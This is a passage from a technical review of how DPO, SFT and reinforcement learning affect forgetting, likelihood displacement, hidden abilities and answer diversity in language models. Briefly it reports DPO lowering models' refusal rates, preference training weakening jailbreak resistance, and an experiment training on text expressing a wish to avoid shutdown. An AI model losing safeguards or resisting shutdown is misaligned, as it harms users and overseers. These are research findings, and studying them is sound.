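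Write m for the margin, which is β times the log of the factor by which training has raised the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one. The DPO loss for one pair is then −log σ(m), and a training step moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The effect of the bracket is easiest to see in a very simple model, which scores an answer by adding up weights θ for its features φ:

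$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\theta\cdot\varphi(x,y)-\log Z(x),\qquad \nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)=\varphi(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\varphi]$$

SFT on the preferred answer y_w updates the model in the direction φ(y_w) − E[φ], so it strengthens every feature that is more common in the training answers than in the model's own. In DPO, the average E[φ] cancels, leaving φ(y_w) − φ(y_l), so only features that differ between the preferred answer and the rejected answer y_l affect the update.

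In the earlier train question, A is a right answer in the model's own style, C is a wrong one, and D is a right answer in a larger model's style. We add E, a wrong answer in the larger model's style. Suppose the starting model is right half the time and uses the larger model's style 1% of the time. The DPO rows omit the factor βσ(−m).

| Training data | Push towards being right | Push towards the larger model's style |
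|---|---|---|
| SFT on D | +0.5 | +0.99 |
| SFT on A | +0.5 | −0.01 |
| DPO, D over E | +1 | 0 |
| DPO, D over C | +1 | +1 |
| DPO, D over A | 0 | +1 |

A rejected answer keeps training from teaching an unwanted trait only if it shares that trait with the preferred answer. Preferring D to E teaches the model to be right without changing its style. Preferring D to C teaches both correctness and style, and preferring D to A teaches only style. Yamamoto and Kawahara's DPO runs failed in roughly this last way, because most of their rejected answers were correct answers in the model's own style.

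In a real network, the cancellation is approximate. Once two answers diverge, the same habit appears in different contexts, so its gradients overlap but don't match exactly. A habit that recurs in every sentence also appears more often in the longer answer.

The factor σ(−m) shrinks the update as the margin grows. It starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.27 at m = 1, 0.12 at m = 2 and 0.02 at m = 4. SFT has no such factor. Its update on a token shrinks only as that token's probability approaches one, so training continues until the model reproduces the answers, including their style.

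In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested the cancellation by counting the bold section headers in a model's answers. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write answers with an exact number of headers, then trained the same model on those answers.

| Training | Headers per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headers | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 headers | 2.9 |
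| DPO, 3 headers over 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 3 headers over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headers over 3 | 1.1 |

When both answers had three headers, DPO barely changed how many headers the model used, whereas SFT on such answers pulled the model towards three. But when the preferred answer had three headers and the rejected one had two, DPO made the model turn nearly every word into a header, although no training answer had more than three. DPO exaggerated the difference between the answers, and the shrinking factor evidently didn't stop it in time.

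### Learning from two weak models

If traits shared by the preferred and rejected answers cancel out, shared mistakes should too, and a model might then learn from two models that are both worse than it is. Geng and colleagues tried this with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model before preference training, which scored 76.0% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths. The training answers came from two smaller Llama models, a 3-billion-parameter model that scored 75.7% and a 1-billion-parameter model that scored 44.4%.

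Geng and Lambert (2026) report in *Research in the Wild*, a talk about this work, that SFT on the 3B model's answers lowered Tülu's score to 70.3% and SFT on the 1B model's answers lowered it to 46.4%. DPO with the 3B answers as chosen and the 1B answers as rejected raised it to 81.5%.

A perfect copy of the 3B teacher would have scored 75.7%, so the teacher's weakness alone can't explain the drop to 70.3%. Imitation must have hurt Tülu in some other way, perhaps by forcing it to reason in an unfamiliar style.

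Geng and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers from older, weaker models. SFT lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, and its score for following explicit instructions from 78.2 to 59.9. DPO, which trained the model to prefer the same answers over even worse ones, raised the two scores from their original values to 64.5 and 81.1.

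Learning rfates may explain part of that gap, since every learning rate they tried for SFT was higher than any they tried for DPO. In another experiment, where the two ranges overlapped, the gap was much smaller. SFT on the 8B model's own answers lowered its average to 62.7, while DPO with those answers preferred over a 3B model's raised it to 64.3. Reversing the pairs gave 63.2, so it mattered which answers were preferred.

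Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the result for logistic regression, a simple classifier with parameters θ. Two teachers label each input x as 0 or 1. Writing y_c for the better teacher's label and y_r for the worse one's, the updates are

$$\text{SFT on the better teacher:}\;\;(y_c-\sigma(\theta\cdot x))\,x\qquad\qquad \text{preference training:}\;\;(y_c-y_r)\,x$$

If the two teachers agree on a label, even a wrong one, the preference update is zero. Averaged over normally distributed inputs, the update points from the worse teacher's parameters towards the better teacher's, and so partly towards the true parameters. The teachers' errors do harm mainly when they align with the student's own. If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs would improve the student when the input has more than 2,000 dimensions.

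The proof requires training to stop early enough. It also assumes the teachers' errors are drawn at random, which is optimistic because language models train on much of the same text and probably share many mistakes.

The method is no longer only experimental. Geng and Lambert describe using such pairs for Olmo 3, an open model released in late 2025. The problems they list include a length-related bias and a model that gave its name as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen.

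### Four objectives compared

DPO and GRPO both make some answers less likely, so perhaps that is why reinforcement learning forgets so little. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this view to Lai and colleagues and set out to test it. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on chemistry questions with four objectives:

| | Only good answers count | Bad answers go down too |
|---|---|---|
| **Fresh answers from the model itself** | REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1 | GRPO |
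| **Fixed answers from other models** | SFT on GPT-4o's answers | SimPO, GPT-4o's answers over wrong answers from an outside model |

REINFORCE had about the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as GRPO, and SimPO resembled SFT. REINFORCE and GRPO, which use fresh answers, also stayed closer to the starting model, as the KL law would predict. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that the protection against forgetting comes from training on fresh answers rather than from including rejected ones.

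REINFORCE and GRPO are similar partly because subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average update when the current model generates the samples. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes how much each prompt counts, but rejected answers still have little effect on the average update. When the answers come from a fixed dataset, subtracting a constant can change the average update, so rejected answers can make it better or worse.

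The SimPO result is harder to generalise for three reasons, one of which is that SimPO has no reference model. In Shenfeld and colleagues' version, the weight on a pair is σ(1 − g), where g is the chosen answer's log-probability minus the rejected one's. If these start at −200 and −150, the weight stays close to 1 until g has risen by almost 50, and it falls to 0.12 only after g has risen by 53. DPO measures g relative to the reference model, so every pair starts at a margin of zero, and with β = 0.1 the σ factor falls to 0.12 after g has risen by 20. The reference model can therefore reduce the weight on a pair much sooner, although it doesn't stop the trained model from moving away from it.

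The learning rates were also unusually high for preference training. Shenfeld and colleagues used the same range for SimPO as for SFT, from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵. When Geng and colleagues trained Tülu with SimPO on weak pairs, they used at most 3 × 10⁻⁷, and the model's average score rose by 5.2 points. Shenfeld and colleagues took the best runs from a range of settings, but those runs can't show how SimPO behaves at rates about 30 times below their lowest.

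Finally, if the outside model that wrote the wrong answers wasn't GPT-4o, the pairs differed in style as well as correctness, like D and C above. Training would then have taught GPT-4o's style instead of cancelling it. Rejected answers don't automatically protect a model, but this experiment may have removed the conditions under which they help.

### Why offline DPO did better in CapTrack

Thede and colleagues also used fixed answers, yet their models forgot far less with DPO than with SFT. Their DPO used a reference model and, in the main runs, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, one-fiftieth of the lowest rate that Shenfeld and colleagues tried for SimPO. Their medical pairs were competing replies to the same request for advice, which were probably more alike than a correct GPT-4o solution and another model's mistake.

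The low learning rate can't fully explain the gap between SFT and DPO, because the gap remained when Thede and colleagues gave both the same rate. The remaining possible explanations are the reference model, the cancellation and the small SFT term that their DPO settings seem to include, but their experiments don't vary these separately.

Shenfeld and colleagues compare models at equal success on the new task, while Thede and colleagues' controlled comparison equalises the amount of training. This difference probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Thede and colleagues chose separate learning rates for their main runs so that SFT and DPO would reach similar scores in the target domain, and DPO's average loss was almost the same there.

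### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

DPO trains a model only to widen the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, so both can lose probability. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the chosen answer's loss likelihood displacement and shows that training on one prompt with one-word answers is enough to cause it. Earlier work had attributed it to large datasets, long answers or limited model capacity.

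"Unintentional Unalignment" (Razin et al., 2024) gave a model a statement to agree or disagree with, and used DPO to train it to prefer "No" to "Never". In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while "Yes" became much more likely.

The cause is the same cancellation that can protect a model from a teacher's style. A language model represents each token z by a vector W_z, and scores it by comparing that vector with its internal state. When DPO adjusts the state, the score of each token changes in proportion to

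$$W_z\cdot\big(W_{\text{chosen}}-W_{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

Suppose each vector is a single number for how negative the word is: −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". The difference between "No" and "Never" is −1, so the score of "No" changes by −1, that of "Never" by −2 and that of "Yes" by +1. The gap between "No" and "Never" has widened as intended, but only the score of "Yes" has gone up. The same problem arises with real vectors, which have thousands of dimensions. Subtracting one answer's vector from the other's cancels the meaning they share, and what remains can point towards an unwanted answer.

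For longer answers, Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal vectors over all the tokens of each answer. Writing H_w and H_l for the totals, their similarity score is

$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

Roughly, the first term measures how much lowering the rejected answer's probability also lowers the chosen answer's, and the second measures how much training on the chosen answer raises its own probability. In models trained on groups of 512 pairs, the chosen answers' probability fell further for groups with higher scores and rose for those with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other was almost no help in predicting these changes.

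This can badly damage safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each unsafe prompt in a set, then used DPO to train it to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so a scoring model chose between them. The model's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

The models had written all of these answers themselves, which suggests that pairing a model's own answers has a drawback, because they tend to resemble each other. Human-labeled pairs from a varied set of models didn't cause the drop. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores worked better still and raised refusal rates.

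Later work has found displacement in ordinary preference data as well. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected answers fell on held-out pairs. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu on pairs of answers from Qwen models, and both log-probabilities also fell in the only two cases where this training made Tülu worse. In those cases, the chosen answers came from a 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from models with 32 or 14 billion, all much stronger than Tülu. The researchers suspect that the training made good answers less likely.

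According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single training step makes an answer more likely if it wins its comparisons more often than the model's current probabilities imply, and less likely if it wins less often. An answer that wins 70% of its comparisons would therefore become less likely if the model's probabilities implied 85%.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a related problem that they call the squeezing effect. It concerns where the probability goes when training pushes an answer down. If each answer has one adjustable score, a step of size η that lowers the log-probability of answer l changes the scores by

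$$\Delta z_l=-\eta\,(1-\pi_l),\qquad \Delta z_i=+\eta\,\pi_i\;\;\text{for every other answer}$$

The likeliest answer gets the biggest boost. With η = 2:

| | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest answer | 0.60 | +1.2 | 0.80 |
| Second answer | 0.20 | +0.4 | 0.12 |
| Third answer | 0.15 | +0.3 | 0.08 |
| Rejected answer | 0.05 | −1.9 | 0.003 |

The rejected answer had a probability of only 5% before training, but the most likely answer gained 20 percentage points. Most of that gain came from two answers that had not been rejected.

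The downward push on the score also doesn't fade as the rejected answer becomes rare, because 1 − π_l approaches 1. DPO keeps pushing until the margin is large. Reinforcement learning with fresh samples stops pushing an answer down once the model no longer generates it. This may be one reason training on rejected answers is safer in GRPO than with fixed pairs.

### Does DPO forget less because it learns less?

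In an informal trial described in an online discussion, researchers used DPO to teach a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to talk like a pirate. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote both the chosen answers, in pirate speech, and the rejected ones, in ordinary English. The Qwen3 model kept its abilities but barely picked up the style. Training it longer at a higher learning rate didn't fix this. Lowering β produced some pirate speech but also broke the model, which sometimes wrote nothing but brackets and asterisks.

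The shrinking update is a plausible explanation. Suppose a pirate answer starts with a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ and training raises it to 10⁻⁵⁰. If the rejected answer's probability stays the same and β is 0.1, the margin is 2.3 and the σ factor, which scales the update, has fallen from 0.5 to 0.09. The loss is now close to its minimum, yet the model would never write the answer. A smaller β slows the fall in the σ factor, but the model can also reduce the loss by making ordinary English less likely, which moves probability to other outputs.

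Bold headers were easier to teach because the model already used them. In the same discussion, another researcher added a line to the prompts asking the model to play a fictional character, and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model then answered like a pirate about 60% of the time. The request presumably made pirate speech more likely from the start. These quick trials lacked systematic controls, so they illustrate the mechanism more than they establish it.

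CapTrack's models show little sign of this. DPO's one clear shortfall in the target domains was in telling causes from correlations in medical papers. SFT's training data included exercises in that skill, while DPO's medical pairs were about giving advice, so the shortfall is more likely due to the data than to the methods.

Learning less could explain why a model loses little ability, but not why it improves when trained on pairs of answers from weak models. When Geng and colleagues trained Tülu to prefer a 3B Qwen model's answers to a 1.5B one's, its average over eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the official Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much stronger models, raised it to 63.0.

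That successful run also caused forgetting in an ability those benchmarks didn't measure. Tülu still refused about 96% of plainly unsafe requests, but its resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals, fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the official data lowered it to 79.1. Geng and colleagues point out that the 3B Qwen model is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B one, so training Tülu to prefer the 3B model's answers may have weakened its resistance. But the 3B Llama model is harder to jailbreak than the 1B one, and preferring its answers still lowered Tülu's resistance to 82.0. They suspect that the prompts, which all of these runs shared, caused the drop.

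## When copying another model's style hides abilities

A lower score after fine-tuning can mean that a model has lost an ability or that it has only stopped using it. One test is to make a change that can't teach the ability, such as rewording the prompt or training briefly on unrelated material. If the score recovers, the ability was still there. If it doesn't, the ability may be gone, or a different change might have restored the score. This makes it much harder to show that an ability is gone than that it survived.

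Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed in 2024 that a language model infers from its prompt which task to perform, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the new task. A different prompt could then restore capabilities that seemed lost, as Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) recount in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) measured a similar effect in a model trained on one set of facts and then another. Within 150 steps of training on the second set, accuracy on the first fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Brief retraining on half of the old data brought it back to nearly 100%, and the same retraining at the end of the second task still brought it to 96%.

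### Chat answers that damaged mathematics

In May 2026, researchers posted an informal study of off-model SFT, meaning SFT on answers that a different model wrote. They paired various student and teacher models and trained each student on its teacher's replies to Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. Most runs used LoRA. They tested the students on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks.

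Most students kept their scores on IFEval and MMLU, but some did much worse on olympiad problems and on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Their MATH-500 scores fell more on harder problems. Removing the few maths questions from the chat data made no difference. The training seems to have interfered with long chains of reasoning, which these maths problems usually need, whereas an MMLU answer is a single token.

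In other experiments, SFT badly damaged instruction-following, so this pattern doesn't always hold. Training on Alpaca may have preserved that skill because the dataset consists of instructions and replies that follow them.

### Four explanations and their tests

Qwen models got worse even when they trained on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which are both stronger, so weak teachers don't explain all the losses. A line fitted to the students' losses and the gaps in ability between teacher and student also predicted a substantial loss where the two were equally good. The correlation between gap and loss depended mostly on the Llama models, which are poor at maths and tended to damage the students that copied them. Without the Llama models, it fell to 0.389.

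The damage correlated only weakly with how surprising the training text was, which the researchers measured as perplexity. Perplexity is high when a model gives the text a low probability. The researchers also trained students on teacher-generated lists of three-digit numbers, which were more surprising than the chat answers but did much less damage. These results count against another possible explanation, that learning very surprising text pushes a model erratically away from its starting point.

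A third explanation is that off-model training adds something like random noise to the weights, which should make the model worse at everything. To test this, the researchers trained the student on its own answers for half of the examples and the teacher's answers for the other half. They labelled the first half "mode A" and the second "mode B" in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. After training, the student was as good at maths as before in mode A but worse in mode B. Since the same weights produced both results, general noise can't be the cause. But the mode A examples also rehearsed the student's usual behaviour, so the experiment doesn't prove that the ability would have survived without them.

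The researchers favour a fourth explanation, that the student adopts a style of reasoning it is bad at using. By style they mean habits such as how a model breaks up a problem, checks its steps and lays out its work. Qwen models, for example, normally use mathematical typesetting and headings, but they stopped after training on answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Reinforcement learning had trained them to reason only in their own style.

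Several results support this explanation, though the researchers consider each of them weak on its own:

- After a little training on generic chat answers that the student had written before the damage, it usually recovered quickly.
- Starting the damaged Qwen model's answer with a few words from its former self also raised its score. The opening might have given away part of the solution, but the same openings helped Llama models much less.
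- Two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a separate reasoning stage lost less when they trained on a teacher's answers without reasoning and then took the tests with reasoning switched on.
- Some students lost less if the training prompts included examples of the teacher's answers, which the researchers removed before testing. This worked for a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model and a DeepSeek model, but less well for two others. Examples from the wrong model never helped.

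The quick recovery is good evidence that the ability survived, because training on generic chat answers can't reteach olympiad mathematics. It is weaker evidence that the copied style was hiding the ability, since training on a model's old answers would tend to reverse any effect of the fine-tuning. The results with the openings are more specific evidence about style, because using an opening doesn't change the model's weights.

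The researchers also had students write answers in pirate speech and then trained them to talk that way without being asked. This did little or no harm, except on IFEval, which penalises some features of pirate speech directly. A strange tone therefore isn't enough to cause the damage, which more likely comes from copying how the teacher works through a problem.

With 200 problems and a score near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so small differences between students could be due to chance. Recovery was incomplete for some models. When the researchers updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model remained partly impaired even after training on its own answers. They also gave one damaged Qwen model up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. This narrowed its gap with the starting model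 but didn't close it. The model may have lost some ability, or the new style may have made some solutions too rare to appear in 64 attempts.

### Surprising text and distant text

These results complicate the idea that forgetting depends on how far the training data is from the starting model. The average surprise of a teacher's text is the teacher's entropy plus KL(teacher‖starting model), just as the rehearsal loss is an entropy plus a KL divergence. Only the KL term measures a difference between the models. If the teacher and the starting model both picked three-digit numbers uniformly at random, the text would be very surprising because each number would have a probability of 1 in 900. But the KL divergence would be zero, and training on the text would on average change nothing. Real models pick some numbers more often than others, and not with identical probabilities, so their divergence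 isn't zero, but it could still be small.

The number lists therefore show that a low probability of the training text isn't enough to predict damage. Distance could still be a cause, but its effect may depend on what the distance consists of, since a new habit of reasoning affects every long solution and a new preference among numbers affects almost nothing.

Damage did increase with surprise in a related experiment from *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026). GPT-4.1 wrote answers expressing either concern for animals or a wish to avoid being shut down, and different models then rewrote them. Training Qwen3.5-4B on its own rewrites lowered its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from about 73% to 67–69%. Rewrites from a larger Qwen model had about the same effect, while those from GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Sonnet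 5 lowered the score to 57–60%.

The students lost more from rewrites that were more surprising to them, but with so few teachers, it is hard to separate the effect of surprise from that of other differences between the teachers. Qwen3.5-4B also didn't show this pattern on 400 maths questions, where it lost a similar amount whichever teacher had written the rewrites.

Surprise may matter most at particular points in a text. De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-32B on answers Claude Opus wrote from a philosophical perspective, and its GPQA score fell from about 70% to 48%. The score was 63% when they computed the loss without the most surprising 5% of tokens, those to which the starting model gave the lowest probability. Average surprise over all tokens could miss a few that force the student into another way of reasoning.

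### Separating a teacher's solutions from its style

If copying a teacher's style harms a student model, the student should learn more from the teacher's solutions when they are written in the student's own style. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* with a method called TESSY. The teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, and the student, Qwen3-8B, take turns writing each response. The teacher writes the parts that solve the problem, and the student writes connecting phrases such as "Okay, let's see". Small classifiers decide when to switch. The student also writes the final answer after the reasoning.

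Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on answers to 80,000 coding questions and tested it on two coding benchmarks and GPQA. All scores are percentages.

| Who wrote the training answers | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.4 | 18.8 | 60.2 |
| Teacher | 22.1 | 8.7 | 55.8 |
| Teacher for the reasoning, student for the final answer | 24.4 | 12.5 | 54.3 |
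| Student for the reasoning, teacher for the final answer | 21.4 | 14.0 | 60.4 |
| Student, after seeing the teacher's answer | 19.3 | 14.2 | 60.6 |
| Student, best of five attempts | 26.1 | 18.3 | 60.6 |
| TESSY | 36.7 | 25.4 | 59.3 |

The GPQA results fit the unfamiliar-style explanation well. Training on the teacher's reasoning lowered the score by four to six points, while training on only its final answers didn't lower it. The coding results fit less well, because training on the teacher's final answers also lowered coding scores substantially. The student also got worse at coding when it wrote everything itself after seeing the teacher's answer, so using its own words didn't prevent the decline.

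TESSY's coding gains may come partly from better training answers, not just familiar style. With a limit of 40,000 tokens, its jointly written answers scored 11 points higher on OJBench than the teacher's own, probably because the teacher often reached the limit before finishing. Training was also intensive, with up to nine epochs at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. A lower learning rate might have reduced the harm from training on the teacher's style, since *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2025) reports that lower rates reduce the loss of general capabilities.

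### Models that stop reasoning or never finish

A model can also score lower because it skips its reasoning. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four small reasoning models on chemistry answers that contained explanations but no separate reasoning stage. For Qwen3-8B, the usual training format inserts an empty reasoning block where the reasoning is missing, and the model learns to copy it.

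Afterwards, Qwen3-8B wrote a complete reasoning stage for only 60% of the questions in GSM8K, a grade-school maths test. It scored 80% overall but 98% when it did reason, which implies about 53% on the rest. It may have skipped reasoning more often on difficult questions, so reasoning might not have corrected every wrong answer. When Twist and colleagues left the empty block out of the loss, the model kept reasoning on most GSM8K questions, but its overall score changed little.

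The training format strongly affected how often a model reasoned. A Llama model reasoned on every GSM8K question after training with empty blocks, but on only 58% after training without any block. Training on reasoning from a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, preserved the habit of reasoning in three of the four models. The other, Olmo-3-7B, completed its reasoning on only 22% of the maths questions and usually broke off partway on the rest.

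De la Fuente and Conmy also found unfinished answers. After they trained all of Qwen3-32B's weights on the Claude Opus answers, the model gave a readable final answer to about 71% of the GPQA questions, compared with 98% before. Letting it write longer answers didn't help. It also did worse than the starting model on the questions it finished, so unfinished answers explain only part of the loss.

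### Recovery after SFT and through reinforcement learning

Further training on generic answers that Qwen3-32B had written itself brought its GPQA score back to 71%, but also removed most of the behaviour that the Claude answers had taught. In a separate run, de la Fuente and Conmy mixed generic answers into the training from the start. The model scored 72% when it had written those answers itself and 39% when Sonnet had answered the same prompts. This suggests that the student needs examples of its own reasoning, not just a broader range of topics. However, they tried only one outside model, in a single run.

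Recovering a lost ability doesn't always undo the new learning. After Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on company documents, the model's IFEval score fell from 85% to 79%. Thinking Machines then added a second stage, in which the trained model wrote answers and the original Qwen3-8B scored each token. The IFEval score rose to 83%, and the score on questions about the documents rose from 36% to 41%. These figures come from the Thinking Machines post, as reproduced in Yiran's online notes.

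Reinforcement learning gives less consistent results. In the off-model study, GRPO on olympiad problems restored some damaged students but not others. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on worked maths solutions. The model's average score on six tests outside the training task peaked at 55.3 early in SFT and fell to 51.1 by the end. Reinforcement learning on maths problems then raised it to 54.6.

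The average recovered almost completely, but the IFEval score, which had dropped from 61.4 to 52.1, rose only to 52.3. Most of the improvement came from tests of knowledge and truthfulness, and the two knowledge scores ended higher than at the earlier peak. Reinforcement learning on maths problems can also teach new skills, so a higher score afterwards is weaker evidence of a hidden ability than recovery through generic chat.

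Jin and colleagues found that the starting point also mattered. In a card game that requires arithmetic, reinforcement learning restored a Llama model's performance under changed rules only if it started from a checkpoint in the middle of SFT, when the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of the original problems. They think this is because reinforcement learning needs a mix of successes and failures.

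### How one shared change can hide many facts

Palit and colleagues show what hidden knowledge might look like inside a network. They trained a small model on facts about invented people, then on facts about new people, with answers (such as cities) drawn from a different set. Recall of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered while the model was still training only on new facts, and then slowly declined.

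They split the change in the scores (before conversion to probabilities) that the model gives to the possible answers for an old fact a into two parts:

$$z_a(t)-z_a(0)=c(t)+v_a(t)$$

Here c is the average change over all old facts of the same kind, and v is the change specific to one fact. Suppose the right city starts with a score of 5, the next-best old city with 2, and the new cities with 1. If training adds 6 to every new city, they reach 7 and the model answers wrongly, but the right city still scores higher than the other old cities. Subtracting the shared change restores the answer. If training has instead lowered the right city's own score to 1, there is no shared change to subtract. In the experiment, subtracting c removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

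Palit and colleagues then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a model pretrained on ordinary text, on new facts and tested it on real facts it could previously recall. They broke the change in each weight matrix into components ordered by size and removed the largest. This restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random component of the same size restored none. Without this removal, recall of the old facts partly recovered during training if the new facts were arbitrary, but never recovered if they had a pattern, such as car models made by carmakers, apparently because the shared change kept helping the model guess the new answers.

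These experiments show that a model can lose access to old knowledge quickly while losing the knowledge itself much more slowly. In the small model, the changes specific to individual facts kept growing through most of the training and eventually exceeded the shared change. The experiments concern facts, and nobody has shown that copying another model's reasoning style affects a model through the same kind of shared change.

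## Loss of variety in the model's answers

A fine-tuned model can score well and still give far fewer different answers than it did before. Researchers call this diversity collapse, or entropy collapse when they measure it as a fall in entropy. If forgetting begins with a model's less common answers, lost variety could be one cause of forgetting, or at least an early sign of it.

### How one right answer crowds out another

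Suppose the model answers the train question with A 25% of the time, B 25% of the time and the wrong answer C the other 50%. Discarding all the wrong answers and nothing else, as in the nearest-policy theorem, would leave A and B at 50% each. Entropy would fall from 1.04 to 0.69 only because the wrong answer was gone, so a fall in entropy does not always mean the model has lost variety among its correct answers.

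In practice, each update uses a small group of samples. If GRPO draws A and three copies of C, and each answer has its own adjustable score, A's score rises, C's falls and B's doesn't move. A is now more common than B by luck. Later groups could restore the balance by chance, but the average update favours whichever right answer is already more common. B also has fewer chances to be reinforced as it becomes rarer. An answer with a 25% probability is missing from 32% of groups of four, and one with a 5% probability is missing from 81%. As *ENVS* (2026) explains, the narrowing compounds because each update samples from a model that earlier updates have narrowed.

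The process stops on this prompt once the model always answers correctly. By then B may be very rare, and updates on other prompts can still change the same parameters.

### The covariance formula

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give a formula for how much entropy changes in one step. Write z for the score the model gives each answer before converting scores to probabilities. For small changes in the scores,

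$$\Delta H\approx-\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(y\mid x),\;\Delta z_y\big)$$

so entropy falls when the scores that rise belong mostly to answers that were already likely. Policy gradient with step size η changes each score by η times the answer's probability times its advantage, which gives

$$\Delta H\approx-\,\eta\;\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(y\mid x),\;\pi(y\mid x)\,A(x,y)\big)$$

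On a problem with one right and one wrong answer, suppose the advantage is the reward minus the success rate. A training step with learning rate η then lowers the entropy of the model's answers by 0.071η if the model is right 80% of the time, and raises it by the same amount if the model is right 20% of the time. Entropy can therefore rise at first on a hard problem, as *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) also derives.

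In practice it mostly falls. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B and was higher for easier prompts. They trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and entropy headed towards zero in all of them. The first 200 of 2,400 steps accounted for 73% of the lost entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. A curve with two fitted constants, a and b, described accuracy R well:

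$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

Accuracy on this curve cannot exceed b − a, its value at zero entropy. Cui and colleagues conclude that training trades entropy for accuracy, though they say the pattern may not be universal. The fit alone is weak evidence for their conclusion, because any two quantities that change quickly and then level off together will lie near a smooth curve.

The covariance formula assumes a separate score for every answer and plain gradient steps, while real training uses shared parameters and more complicated optimisers. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between the covariance and the actual change in entropy, and suggests the optimiser may be the cause. The formula probably predicts the direction of the change in entropy better than its size.

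Rejected answers matter more for variety than they seem to for forgetting. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that entropy collapsed quickly when training used only right answers and stayed high when it used only wrong ones. With fresh samples and fixed rewards, the two should have the same average update, so the difference probably comes from individual samples. If A and B are right answers and C is wrong, raising the probability of A lowers that of every other answer, including B, while lowering the probability of C raises both A and B.

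### One attempt against many

Accuracy on a single attempt can't show whether a model has lost its rarer solutions. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. For a problem that the model solves with probability p,

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first problem 95% of the time and never solves the second. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 47.5%, but average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

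Yue and colleagues found that in maths, coding and visual reasoning, models trained with verifiable rewards did better than their starting models when given one attempt per problem, but worse when given many. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem. During another training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

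Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain this pattern, even with so many attempts, because it also appears in the coding results, where passing a full set of unit tests by guessing is nearly impossible. Yue and colleagues also read the starting model's reasoning on the hardest grade-school maths problems it solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25.

Lower entropy explained only part of the gap in pass@k. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's improved its pass@k slightly, but it stayed below the starting model's. A higher temperature spreads probability over many tokens, but it can't bring back a particular solution that has become extremely unlikely.

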